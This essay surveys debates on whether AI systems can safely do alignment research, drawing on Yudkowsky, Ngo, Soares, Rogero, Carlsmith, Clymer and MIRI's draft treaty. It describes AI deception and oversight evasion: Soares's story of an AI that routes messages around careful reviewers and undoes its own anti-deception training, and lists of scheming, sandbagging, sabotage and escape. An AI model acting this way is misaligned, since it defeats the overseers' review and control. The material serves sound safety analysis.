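The most disputed claim is that research and planning in other domains use the same skills. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about it in September 2021, in a written conversation that Soares moderated. Ngo suggested that AI could speed up alignment research before becoming dangerous. He expected systems trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would be more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, because it seemed to require writing AI code and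 modelling human psychology in great detail.

Yudkowsky argued by analogy that developers can't train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones. They might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them. He thought people who propose an AI that does one thing and not another often fail to see what the two have in common. As a hint that abilities overlap, he pointed out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they can still design cars. GPT-3 had also generalised across subjects far more than the economist Robin Hanson, an earlier opponent of his, had thought likely.

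Ngo answered that evolution had shaped human brains for survival and competition, and very little for science, so it might be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said people would overestimate the difference as long as they did not know what the two abilities share. Ngo thought ignorance could also mislead people the opposite way, by making them lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky granted this, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the parts of the brain that serve them, would be more inclined to assume that any being able to see could also hear.

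Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining what the abilities share, so his case in the conversation depends heavily on the comparison with cars. That comparison works because everybody already knows that paint has nothing to do with driving. But he and Ngo disagreed about whether designing an experiment and manipulating a reviewer differ as little as two colours of paint.

Ngo's best evidence was GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He added that he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning on complex tasks before they could reason. Companies now use a great deal of that training, so his evidence is weaker than it was in 2021, although language models did learn some reasoning from text alone.

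### Proteins and proofs

AI has made real contributions to science without general planning. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without modelling people or choosing its own projects. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, itself cites protein-structure prediction as a field in which AI surpassed top human professionals after spending little or no time at their level.

Formal theorem proving is another example. It uses a language so precise that a computer can check every step. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program derived equations from other equations until it had what the proof required.

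Even a system that plans can be confined to one domain. MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. It looks ahead through possible moves and abandons lines of play that go badly. That resembles dropping a failed approach in research, but the program can't plan anything outside Go. The third step of the argument is therefore false as a claim about all planning.

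Pessimists answer that people had already turned protein structure prediction and the Robbins conjecture into well-posed problems. Before AlphaFold, biologists had decided that predicting structures was worthwhile, determined many thousands of structures in the laboratory, and agreed on ways to score a prediction. Mathematicians had stated the Robbins conjecture as equations. The programs still had to do a hard search, but people had specified what to search for and how to recognise it.

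Yudkowsky conceded much of this to Ngo. He thought someone could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic. Human mathematicians choose sub-goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, but a separate search program might choose a prover's sub-goals without reflecting on itself. A system might even prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns and searching deeply. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would switch to that research at once.

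Yudkowsky gave several reasons why science is harder to do safely than mathematics. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Scientists also form hypotheses about the real world, so a system that does science has to model that world. To design an experiment, the system must search for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another, which he counted as planning. He thought a system that only analysed data from a particle collider that people had built and run might be safer than one that designs its own experiments, but more dangerous than one that does only mathematics.

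By this standard, Bengio's predictor starts planning when it ranks experiments. But it can rank them without accounting for how a person will react, so its planning is fairly limited and closer to AlphaGo Zero's than to a schemer's.

In their answer, the pessimists concede that an AI can do superhuman scientific work without general planning, provided that people have posed the problem well. This is compatible with the limited kinds of AI help that some pessimists accept. They still claim that general reasoning is needed to pose the problems and to do any research that nobody has managed to pose this way. How much that restricts a narrow assistant depends on how much alignment research people can pose this way, and Yudkowsky expected that to be very little. He told Ngo that helping to solve alignment has no significant overlap with producing a machine-readable proof. So far, alignment researchers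 have no equivalent of a proof checker for whether an AI smarter than its overseers will stay honest.

### Whether generality is a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. This view rules out the intermediate system that someone who wants a narrow assistant might hope for, one general enough to pose modest research problems but not to plan against its users. Ruthenis shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but does not claim to speak for them.

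Ruthenis compares general reasoning to Turing-completeness. A system of rules is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Ordinary programming languages have this property, but a calculator that only adds and multiplies does not. Ruthenis thinks people can similarly form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe and build further concepts on top of it, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as one strategy. This ability lets a mind learn any subject, while a mind without it can only vary what it already knows.

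If that is right, a general intelligence can't specialise in a safe subject. Ruthenis gives the example of mathematics, whose fields deal with objects that behave in drastically different ways. A system able to invent a new field must be able to master unfamiliar ideas, and it could use that ability to work out how to deceive people. Even if developers removed everything it had learned about deception, it could reinvent the methods. A research assistant would therefore be either too weak to produce new results or itself dangerous. Soares made the same argument about Drexler's separate services. Either they fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and don't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

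The first commenter on Ruthenis's post did not believe any such threshold remained to be crossed. Engineers had found ways to build abilities in logic, strategy games, language and art without the core of general intelligence that people once thought these needed. The commenter also thought Turing-completeness suggested a different conclusion, because its threshold is extremely low. Rule 110, in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and its neighbours', is Turing-complete. If thinking is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold by 1995, and researchers could learn what they need from systems too weak to do harm.

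Ruthenis replied that without a general ability, animal minds would be more diverse and people would be able to understand much less of the world. This is some evidence that people are general, though they might not notice what they can't understand. It does not rule out minds between general and narrow. Ruthenis also argued that general intelligence needs a large stock of concepts and learned habits to work on, since otherwise programmers would have built it last century. That would explain a high threshold, but it makes generality less like Turing-completeness, which very simple rules can achieve.

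One side of the comparison also lacks a definition. In the comments on *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI*, which draws a similar analogy, one reader objected that Turing-completeness is a rigorous concept and the ability to pursue any goal is not. If "any goal" is taken literally, the reader argued, most goals would specify the position of every atom in the universe, and averaged over all such goals, acting at random works as well as a person's best effort. Another reader answered that most Turing machines also produce enormous, nearly random outputs that no real computer could reproduce. The reply shows that strange cases need not invalidate a concept, but it does not define the ability to pursue any goal.

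Ruthenis's claim is hard to test. When someone told a 2023 language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked it to add 3, the model answered 2. Ruthenis supposed that the model had a ready-made slot for variables, and that a vast collection of similar slots explained its more impressive answers. Asking a system to invent a new science would be a decisive test, but Ruthenis thinks any system able to pass it would already be able to defeat humanity.

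Ruthenis expected assistants below the threshold to produce no useful results. Some evidence now comes from easier tests, in which AI agents have outdone researchers' one-shot ideas for reducing known alignment faults. Either those agents have crossed the threshold, or useful alignment research can be done below it. Ruthenis could say they have crossed it, because the post allows for a "weak" AGI whose general ability has little influence at first, but the threshold would then be a poor guide to when a system becomes dangerous. A pessimist could instead reply that people chose the faults and set the tests in advance, which is the argument about well-posed problems again.

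The four-step argument does not depend on a threshold. If generality comes in degrees, the question is whether AI becomes good enough at alignment research before it becomes able to take over, which is also what Elverlin's bet was about. Ngo thought there was probably a large gap between those two levels of ability. Yudkowsky thought an AGI about as clever as a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one as clever as Einstein.

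Ngo suggested that developers could build a system in between by training it on experiments that last hours or days, so that it reasoned well over short periods but lost track of its aims after a week or a month. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's memory was a sensible precaution, but doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text), could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, which means his proposal would need a wide margin.

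### How harmless habits could combine into deception

Even a system that can plan in general needs some knowledge of its own situation to plan about it. Ngo thought an AI might solve scientific problems with very little awareness that it was an AI or that people were training it. That is plausible for a system that reads only collider data, but much less plausible for a chatbot such as Claude, whose developers deliberately trained it on facts about itself.

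Developers might accept that the system understands its situation and train it not to think about deceiving anyone. Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes how this could fail. In his story, an AI is trying to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Training has given it internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of deceptive thoughts and shut them down.

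The AI puts the instructions for many experiments into one very long message. It then simplifies the plan and looks for flaws, a habit that has worked well recently. It finds that the laboratory has taken disproportionately long to start work after long messages. Extrapolating from this, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

The delay actually occurs because the operators read long messages carefully and often reject them. The AI has no memory of the rejections because its developers removed those cases from training so that it would not learn to resist interruption. Its training also prevents it from considering how to avoid the operators' review. But it can still treat an unexplained delay as an obstacle, as a general problem-solver must be able to do.

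So the AI looks for patterns in the delays, which depend on how novel the instructions are and on the style of the operators' questions that day. Its next thoughts would be about the operators, but the mechanisms shut those thoughts down and the work stalls. A monitoring process detects the stall and restarts the work, which then stalls again.

The monitoring process then uses another useful method, translating a hard problem into a standard form and solving it there. It represents the situation as a graph, a network of points and weighted connections, with a goal to reach. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check the AI's messages. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen much smaller requests first and then send the long one on a particular weekday.

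The AI has a plan for getting past its reviewers, although no single step looked deceptive. The mechanisms for detecting deception did not react because they had never worked on graphs. Extending them to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through a network. When the AI translates the solution back, it finds that it had the knowledge it needed all along. It begins to investigate why it could not think about certain topics, and to repair the fault.

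Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real systems to think like this. He argues more generally that deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI achieve its immediate aims, and that a system good at discovering useful facts may discover this one in many ways. Developers can block particular thoughts with little loss of ability, but preventing the system from combining useful habits in new ways would cripple it as a researcher. Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI with aims that deception would not help it achieve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless habits start to combine in ways that lead toward deception.

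Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, thought people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major companies who seemed to think penalties might be enough. He also expected training for honest reports to run into a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own workings without caring about reporting them. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its training by translating the problem into a graph rather than in a more ordinary way, and Soares agreed the question was fair.

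The story plausibly explains how a general researcher could come to plan around its overseers, but it starts with an AI that already has all the general habits. It also assumes that the AI is pursuing an aim that review obstructs, and the ability to plan does not by itself supply one (Soares argues separately that long tasks tend to produce such an aim). A system like AlphaFold could not come to plan around its overseers in this way, because it has no general method for getting around obstacles and no reason to consider who will read its output.

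## Where alignment pessimists draw the line between tool and researcher

Alignment pessimists accept some AI help with research, and some of them use it themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They used language models for background research and some of the drafting, though people wrote most of the final text and reviewed all of it. Joe Rogero, who commented on an earlier version of the treaty, also uses language models a good deal in his work, but he argues in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment* (2025) that any AI able to make real progress on alignment would be catastrophically dangerous.

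### Weak and strong superalignment

OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan was to have AI work out how to align superintelligence. In the chapter *An Alchemy, Not a Science* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish weak superalignment, in which AI helps people understand AI systems, from strong superalignment, in which AI solves the alignment problem itself.

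Weak superalignment mostly means using AI to help with interpretability, research that tries to read what goes on inside a model. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a relatively unintelligent AI could help with this, but deny that it amounts to a plan for alignment. Being able to read a model doesn't give researchers the ability to change what it pursues. For example, an interpretability tool might find a pattern inside a chatbot that becomes active just before it flatters someone. Its developers could use this pattern as a warning, but they still wouldn't know how to build a chatbot with no tendency to flatter. If they trained the chatbot until the pattern disappeared, it might keep flattering people through a different internal mechanism.

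Scher and colleagues describe the same gap. Researchers can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that are associated with certain inputs or outputs, but nobody can adjust its billions of numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more positive about interpretability and calls it "an important foundation stone" for a possible future science of artificial minds, though such a foundation is still far from a method for building safe AI.

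Yudkowsky and Soares reject strong superalignment, the plan to have an AI solve alignment. They write in their book that the AI it requires would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy." They think an AI of human ability could not solve alignment, and would say so if it were honest. They argue that an AI that could solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that people can't trust such an AI until they have solved alignment.

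*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the book's online companion, explains why the pessimists set the bar so high. People who tackle alignment directly tend to look for a much deeper understanding of intelligence and of how to build its critical components, and scientists have made only a little progress towards that in seventy years. This slow progress is evidence that the problem is hard, but not that only a genius could solve it, since a very large amount of competent work might also be enough. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Josh Clymer, writing as joshc (2025), replies that AI agents people can trust with year-long research tasks would suffice.

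The companion's second objection is that people can't tell correct solutions to alignment from incorrect ones. Developers could keep asking the AI for new ideas until they saw no flaws in one, but that might only be because the idea had become too complicated for them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers in the field have not shown they can tell good plans from bad ones, even when people write the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and there are years to think. This objection doesn't depend on how clever the AI is, since an honest assistant of ordinary ability could also produce a convincing plan that fails.

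### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

Rogero was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt imagined AIs that outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other computer-based research, and that try hard to do what their developers want. Rogero thinks this combination makes no sense as a stage on the way to solving alignment.

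His argument compares two levels of ability. Let *s* be the lowest level at which an AI could solve alignment, and *r* the lowest level at which a misaligned AI would notice its misalignment and successfully act on it. An AI with ability *a* could then safely do the work only if:

*s* ≤ *a* < *r*

Rogero doubts that any such level exists, first because instructions are ambiguous. Developers could tell the AI to consult a person whenever it meets a trade-off, but trade-offs are so common that it would never get anything done. If they tell it to ask only about substantial ones, it has to judge which those are. An AI that does this well is good at understanding and reconciling competing values, so Rogero expects it to be good at understanding its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AI systems.

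Whether an AI has reason to examine its own aims depends more on what it researches than on the trade-offs it makes. A coding assistant constantly balances speed against readability, and this gives it no reason to examine its aims. But an AI that studies hidden goals in models can hardly avoid the question of whether it has any, because it is a model too.

Rogero is over 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would probably be smart enough to wonder why it should. He is less sure that it could win a conflict, and gives 60% odds that a misaligned model with the abilities in Greenblatt's example would basically mean defeat for humanity. His argument does not depend entirely on the 60% estimate, because an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage the work or refuse to help.

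He also quotes a colleague's list of what would happen if people asked a slightly superhuman AI to work on alignment:

- It admits that it is stumped too.
- It knows that helping is against its interests, so it is unhelpful or tries to escape control.
- It is confidently wrong and leads people to disaster, as human researchers would.
- It visibly gets nowhere.

Rogero leaves an AI that solves part of the problem off the list because he thinks partial alignment makes a more capable AI basically no safer until the problem is very nearly solved. Much of his disagreement with people who hope for AI help comes from this belief. His reasons are that present language models are not aligned, and that any degree of misalignment seems to give a smart AI a reason to seize power from people.

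Rogero thinks AI companies would miss a safe level even if one exists. If the range between *s* and *r* is 10% wide and each new model is 20% more capable than the last, a company whose current model is 5% below *s* would overshoot the whole range with its next one. Rogero gives 2% odds that companies will find a safe level and stay there. The example treats ability as a single number, as Rogero mostly does. If a system's research skills could improve faster than its ability to act against people, the range would be wider.

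The argument also assumes that the AI is misaligned. Rogero says this is part of the premise, since anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need its help with alignment. That does not quite follow, because an AI only just capable enough to take over the research may be much easier to align than superintelligence, as Greenblatt replied.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would allow

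Some people hope to use AI to make humans intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves. In the comments on his post, Rogero did not think this hope justified letting AI companies continue. But he would "perhaps be in favor" of narrow AIs for the purpose if a treaty could specify them without enormous exploitable loopholes, which he thought might be possible.

The draft treaty MIRI published the following month does not define narrow AI. Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. They concede that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Their treaty text defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

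In place of a definition of narrow AI, the draft mainly limits the computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only training techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations.

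Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. The upper limit is slightly below the compute developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. So a model trained only on proteins faces the same limits as one trained on the whole internet, unless it gets an exception.

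The draft also restricts research, and these restrictions do depend on subject matter. It permits and encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as this does not advance general cognitive abilities. It restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, and leaves doubtful cases to a division of the technical body. An AI that helps biologists study the genetics of intelligence would probably count as an application. An AI that helps with alignment research is harder to place, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

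The draft lets people keep using existing models and bans only heavy retraining, above 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them publicly, so nobody could recall those. Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They say that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

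The case for leaving existing models alone has become weaker since then. METR found that researchers at Anthropic who used models as assistants accounted for much of the company's faster progress. This is still short of automating AI development, but the draft did not find this kind of contribution in the models of August 2025.

### Three ways to draw the line

Between them, these texts distinguish a tool from a researcher by how capable the system is, what kind of output it gives, and who chooses the direction of the work. None of them sets out a list of criteria.

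Pessimists draw the line mainly by capability, but they set it at different levels. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against strong superalignment in their book is about an AI that exceeds human geniuses. Rogero sets the limit lower, since he thinks even meaningful progress on alignment takes a catastrophically dangerous level of competence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets it lower still, because it aims to stop development before any AI can automate AI research. The limits differ partly because Yudkowsky and Soares were asking what it takes to solve alignment, while Scher and colleagues wanted a safety margin.

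The book and the treaty text also define superintelligence differently. According to Lawfare, the book describes an AI that exceeds every human "at almost every mental task." A system that knew only computer security would not meet that description, however well it planned. It would meet the treaty's definition if its plans could destroy humanity, so the treaty's definition better covers narrow systems whose reasoning is dangerous.

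Weak and strong superalignment differ in what they produce. Weak superalignment produces interpretations of a model, such as an explanation of what one part of it does, while strong superalignment produces a method for building a safe model. People can check an interpretation against the model it describes, but a method for aligning superintelligence has to work on a system that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

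The texts are least explicit about direction, meaning who decides what to try next. The distinction is implied in the difference between Rogero's own use of language models and a plan to hand them the whole problem. His point about trade-offs also shows that direction is a matter of degree, because an AI that settles ambiguities in its instructions already chooses some of the direction. The draft treaty has no rule about who directs research, and it restricts research on more capable AI whether a person or a machine is in charge.

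### Four research assistants

Each of the following assistants could work on the project to stop a chatbot from flattering people.

| Assistant | Capability it needs | Output | Who chooses the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Modest for a short script, high for a large program | Code that people can run and test | People |
| Literature-search agent | Modest for finding papers, higher for judging them | A list of papers and a summary | People choose the question, and the agent chooses which leads to follow |
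| Agent that labels features | Modest for simple features, perhaps very high for a superhuman model | A reading of a model | People choose the model, and the agent proposes the labels |
| Agent that invents and tests training methods | That of a competent researcher, at least for known faults | A method for changing a model | People choose the fault and the test, and the agent chooses the approach |

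The coding assistant looks most like a tool, because people choose the task and can run the script to see whether it works. By the capability criterion, though, whether it counts as a tool depends on which model writes the script. Writing a script that asks a chatbot a thousand questions takes far less general ability than a frontier model has. If developers replaced that model with a superhuman one, people would still choose the task and get the same script, but Yudkowsky and Soares would no longer trust the assistant. The output criterion also needs care, because code can be anything from that script to a program for training a more capable AI, which the draft treaty would restrict.

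The literature-search agent causes more trouble by influencing the direction of research than through its output. A reader can open the papers on its list and check what they report, but can't easily see which papers it left out. If it skips all the papers on whether training chatbots against flattery makes them contradict people who are right, the team may never think to test for that. The agent has then influenced which experiment comes next, even though a person formally chose it. Scher and colleagues accepted some of this influence when they used language models for background research.

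The agent that labels features is the clearest example of weak superalignment. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that seems to stand for something, such as a request for praise. The agent might read a hundred passages that activate a feature, propose the label "the user wants approval", and predict which new passages will activate it. The researchers can compare the predictions with what the model does, so they have a good chance of catching a wrong label.

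This agent counts as a tool under the output criterion however good it becomes, but it may not under the capability criterion, because it has to understand whatever it labels. A small model might recognise a request for praise, but a superhuman model could use concepts that no person has, and an agent able to explain those might need to be superhuman too. Simon Lermen, a pessimist who commented on Rogero's post, doubted that a language model could ever fully interpret another of similar ability. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by accepting help only from a relatively unintelligent AI, but such an AI may not be able to interpret the models that worry them most.

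The three criteria conflict most over agents that invent and test training methods. These agents produce methods for making a model behave better, which puts them on the strong side of the book's distinction. Yet such agents already exist, including Anthropic's automated researchers, and they do not exceed human geniuses. People kept control of the general direction by choosing which faults to address and setting the tests, while the agents decided what to try.

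Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that reducing flattery in today's chatbots is not solving alignment. In the book's companion, they dismiss the hope that developers can train an AI until it mostly acts nice and that its good behaviour will last when it becomes superintelligent. The distinction is fair, but it changes the output criterion, which now has to separate methods that pass a test on present models from methods that would work on superintelligence. Nobody can yet tell these apart by looking at the methods.

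The draft treaty would not settle the case either, because legal research could become restricted depending on what the agent found. The agent could run experiments below 10²² FLOP without approval. If it invented a new technique, developers could not use the technique in a larger run until the technical body added it to the approved list. If the technique also made general-purpose models significantly more capable, the research itself would become restricted.

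### A blurred line and a moving one

Critics can object that the pessimists' line between tool and researcher is vague, which would leave some cases undecided even if AI never improved again. They can also object that the line moves as models improve, so a case that is clearly on one side this year could be on the other next year.

The line is vague. "Relatively unintelligent" and "smart enough to solve alignment" do not correspond to any test score, and the draft treaty relies on phrases such as "materially advance". Pessimists can reply that an agent that labels something as a request for praise still differs greatly from one that designs a successor smarter than any person, even if nobody can say exactly where between them a tool becomes a researcher.

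This reply is right, and the pessimists' argument depends only on the clear cases at the two ends. They claim that solving alignment lies well past the blurred region, and they can claim this without knowing where the region starts. Uncertainty about its start is also a reason to stop early. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. Any precise limit is partly arbitrary, but it can still prevent harm, as a speed limit can.

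The reply is less useful to someone who has to decide about an assistant in the blurred region, where the agent that invents training methods already is. A company can know that a feature labeller is safe and a superhuman alignment researcher is not, and still not know whether to let this agent choose which faults to work on, or run for a month without review.

People who complain that the pessimists' line keeps moving are partly confusing the line with the systems that cross it. In 2024, "coding assistant" described a program that suggested short snippets, and in 2026 it described one that ran code and delegated hours of work. If the pessimists' limit is the point where an AI could outwit its overseers, the limit has stayed put while coding assistants have moved towards it. An approval based on the product's name would therefore go out of date even though the principle behind it still held.

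The practical measures have to change over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself. This is why the draft restricts research as well as training and lets officials lower the limits quickly.

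Limits on training can also miss improvements that need no new training. The draft lists prompting among the methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, and recognises that new ways of prompting could make an old model much better at some task. A better harness could do the same. A model that was a tool when inspectors approved it could then do a researcher's job. The draft has officials watch for this, but once the model is public they could do little except control the chips that run it.

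The pessimists would have a more serious problem if they moved the line themselves. Rogero holds that AI can't make meaningful progress on alignment without catastrophically dangerous competence. Anthropic's agents have since reduced known faults, and nobody has reported that they posed that kind of danger. Either this counts as meaningful progress and Rogero was wrong, or it doesn't count because the faults were too easy to fix. The second answer is consistent with what he wrote, since by alignment he means an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so on reflection. But if pessimists reclassify every success as too easy, no result could count against them until AI had aligned a superintelligence.

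Lermen's comment suggests a better answer, because he said in advance what he expected. He compared alignment to an excavation that may be all sand or sand over bedrock. Anyone with enough shovels can clear the sand, which stands for the many small problems he expects AI to solve, including some in interpretability. The bedrock would be problems such as guaranteeing that an AI lets people correct it, which he thinks may take breakthroughs beyond human ability. On this view, success with flattery is expected and is little evidence of whether AI can solve the bedrock problems.

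Rogero's comparison would be easier to test if pessimists named the bedrock problems before AI systems attempted them. Guaranteeing that models stay open to correction is a reasonable first candidate. If agents no more capable than today's found a training method that achieved this, and it kept working in models much stronger than the agents, Rogero's limit would be too low. If such agents instead fixed one known fault after another but every method failed on the next generation of models, that would support the pessimists' distinction between helping with the sand and solving alignment.

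## The view that an assistant may be general if it can be trusted

Some researchers accept that a really useful research assistant will be a general reasoner, and still think the plan can work. Rogero argued that an AI able to solve alignment would be smart enough to notice its own misaligned goals and act on them. Joe Carlsmith, Josh Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt reply that developers may be able to build one without such goals, or at least one whose goals wouldn't lead it to sabotage the work. They ask how capable the assistant has to be, and whether people can trust it at that level.

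### Research that an experiment can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims for an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. Carlsmith thinks it is probably much easier, and that an alignment MVP would then provide fast and plentiful labour for the rest of the problem.

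Developers will struggle to get good research out of an AI if they can't tell good research from bad, so Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to improve, such as a chatbot's score on a test for flattery. In what he calls normal science, researchers argue about what a result means, but they can settle many of the arguments by running another experiment or checking the mathematics. Much alignment research is like this, and Carlsmith calls it empirical. One of his examples is the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models trained further on insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. He expects such work to be about as hard to judge as biology or physics. It has an advantage over them, since researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

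Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can check by the time somebody has to rely on it. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, definitions of agency, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count in this sense because observations could test it.

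One project can involve measurement, normal science and conceptual work. Researchers trying to make a chatbot flatter users less can measure whether a new training method lowers its flattery score. If the chatbot then starts contradicting users who are right, they can use normal science to find out why. The question of whether it would stay honest once it was much smarter than its users is conceptual, since nobody can run that test yet.

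People have a poor record of judging conceptual work, as lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the effective altruism movement spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, even though both were honest humans.

### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to help automate conceptual research. This could work because experiments can show whether a way of evaluating research works. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, they would have obtained sound work that they couldn't have judged alone. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical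 arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers. Automated researchers could run many such experiments and invent better ones.

People could also study the AI that produces the research. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which is some evidence about how it will do on level 3. Interpretability might add evidence about whether the model is trying to do the task.

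In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI agents reduced known alignment faults, which is early evidence that AI can do the more measurable part of alignment research. But the agents were improving scores on public benchmarks, so their success supports Carlsmith's optimism mainly for the easiest kind of research. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, based on a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, says that current models can do mathematics, write code and review literature, but can't do good philosophy or theoretical alignment research.

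Many pessimists think the main difficulty is conceptual. Carlsmith agrees that building safe superintelligence will require conceptual advances. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will not require them, just as developers might build an AI that does physics without making much progress in physics themselves.

A harder problem for the proposal is finding out what an assistant has missed. A researcher can check a flaw that the assistant points out in a safety argument, but has nothing in particular to check when the assistant reports that the argument is sound. Researchers can plant errors to see how often an assistant misses mistakes, but this only tests for the kinds of mistakes people already know how to plant.

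### How Carlsmith thinks it could fail

Carlsmith lists several ways in which the plan might fail:

- No amount of research at the level of top human experts is enough to solve alignment.
- It would have been enough, but developers run out of time or don't commit enough computing power and staff.
- Developers lack the data to train a good alignment researcher, because the field is young and has few experts, or they neglect the tedious work of fitting an AI to the job.
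- People can't evaluate the research. The AI may play to their biases, cheat on their checks, or produce work they don't know what to make of.
- The AI schemes, and either sabotages the research or deliberately does worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

He worries less that AI will be unable to do the research, because he expects any AI that could escape human control to be able to do the research too.

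Carlsmith has sometimes encountered the view that any AI doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He calls this view "if science then scheming" and isn't convinced by it. Scheming requires long-term goals, planning, and an understanding of one's own situation, and an assistant might not need all of these. Alignment research has a long-term aim, but an AI working on one interpretability experiment could aim only to finish that experiment, and may not need to know much about its own situation.

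Gillen writes in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that one of his past mistakes was not seeing why a system needs some goal-directedness to get from a language model's abilities to a researcher's. Carlsmith could accept that need, since finishing an experiment is also a goal. They would still disagree about how far into the future a good researcher's goals must reach.

If the available AIs turned out to be schemers, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan. Some researchers study how to get useful work out of AIs they don't trust, but he considers relying on them a frightening and at best temporary option.

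### Trusted with a year's work

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an AI able to solve alignment would have to exceed humanity's geniuses. Clymer, an AI safety researcher who posts as joshc, thinks developers only need agents they can trust with machine-learning research projects that would take an expert about a year, though they might have to run thousands of these agents together.

Developers would start with one-year projects, on which they can still reliably check that AI agents followed instructions. They would then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with two-year projects. This works only if building that system takes the agents no more than a year. The new system would then build the next one, and so on, until people could also trust AI with work such as leadership and diplomacy.

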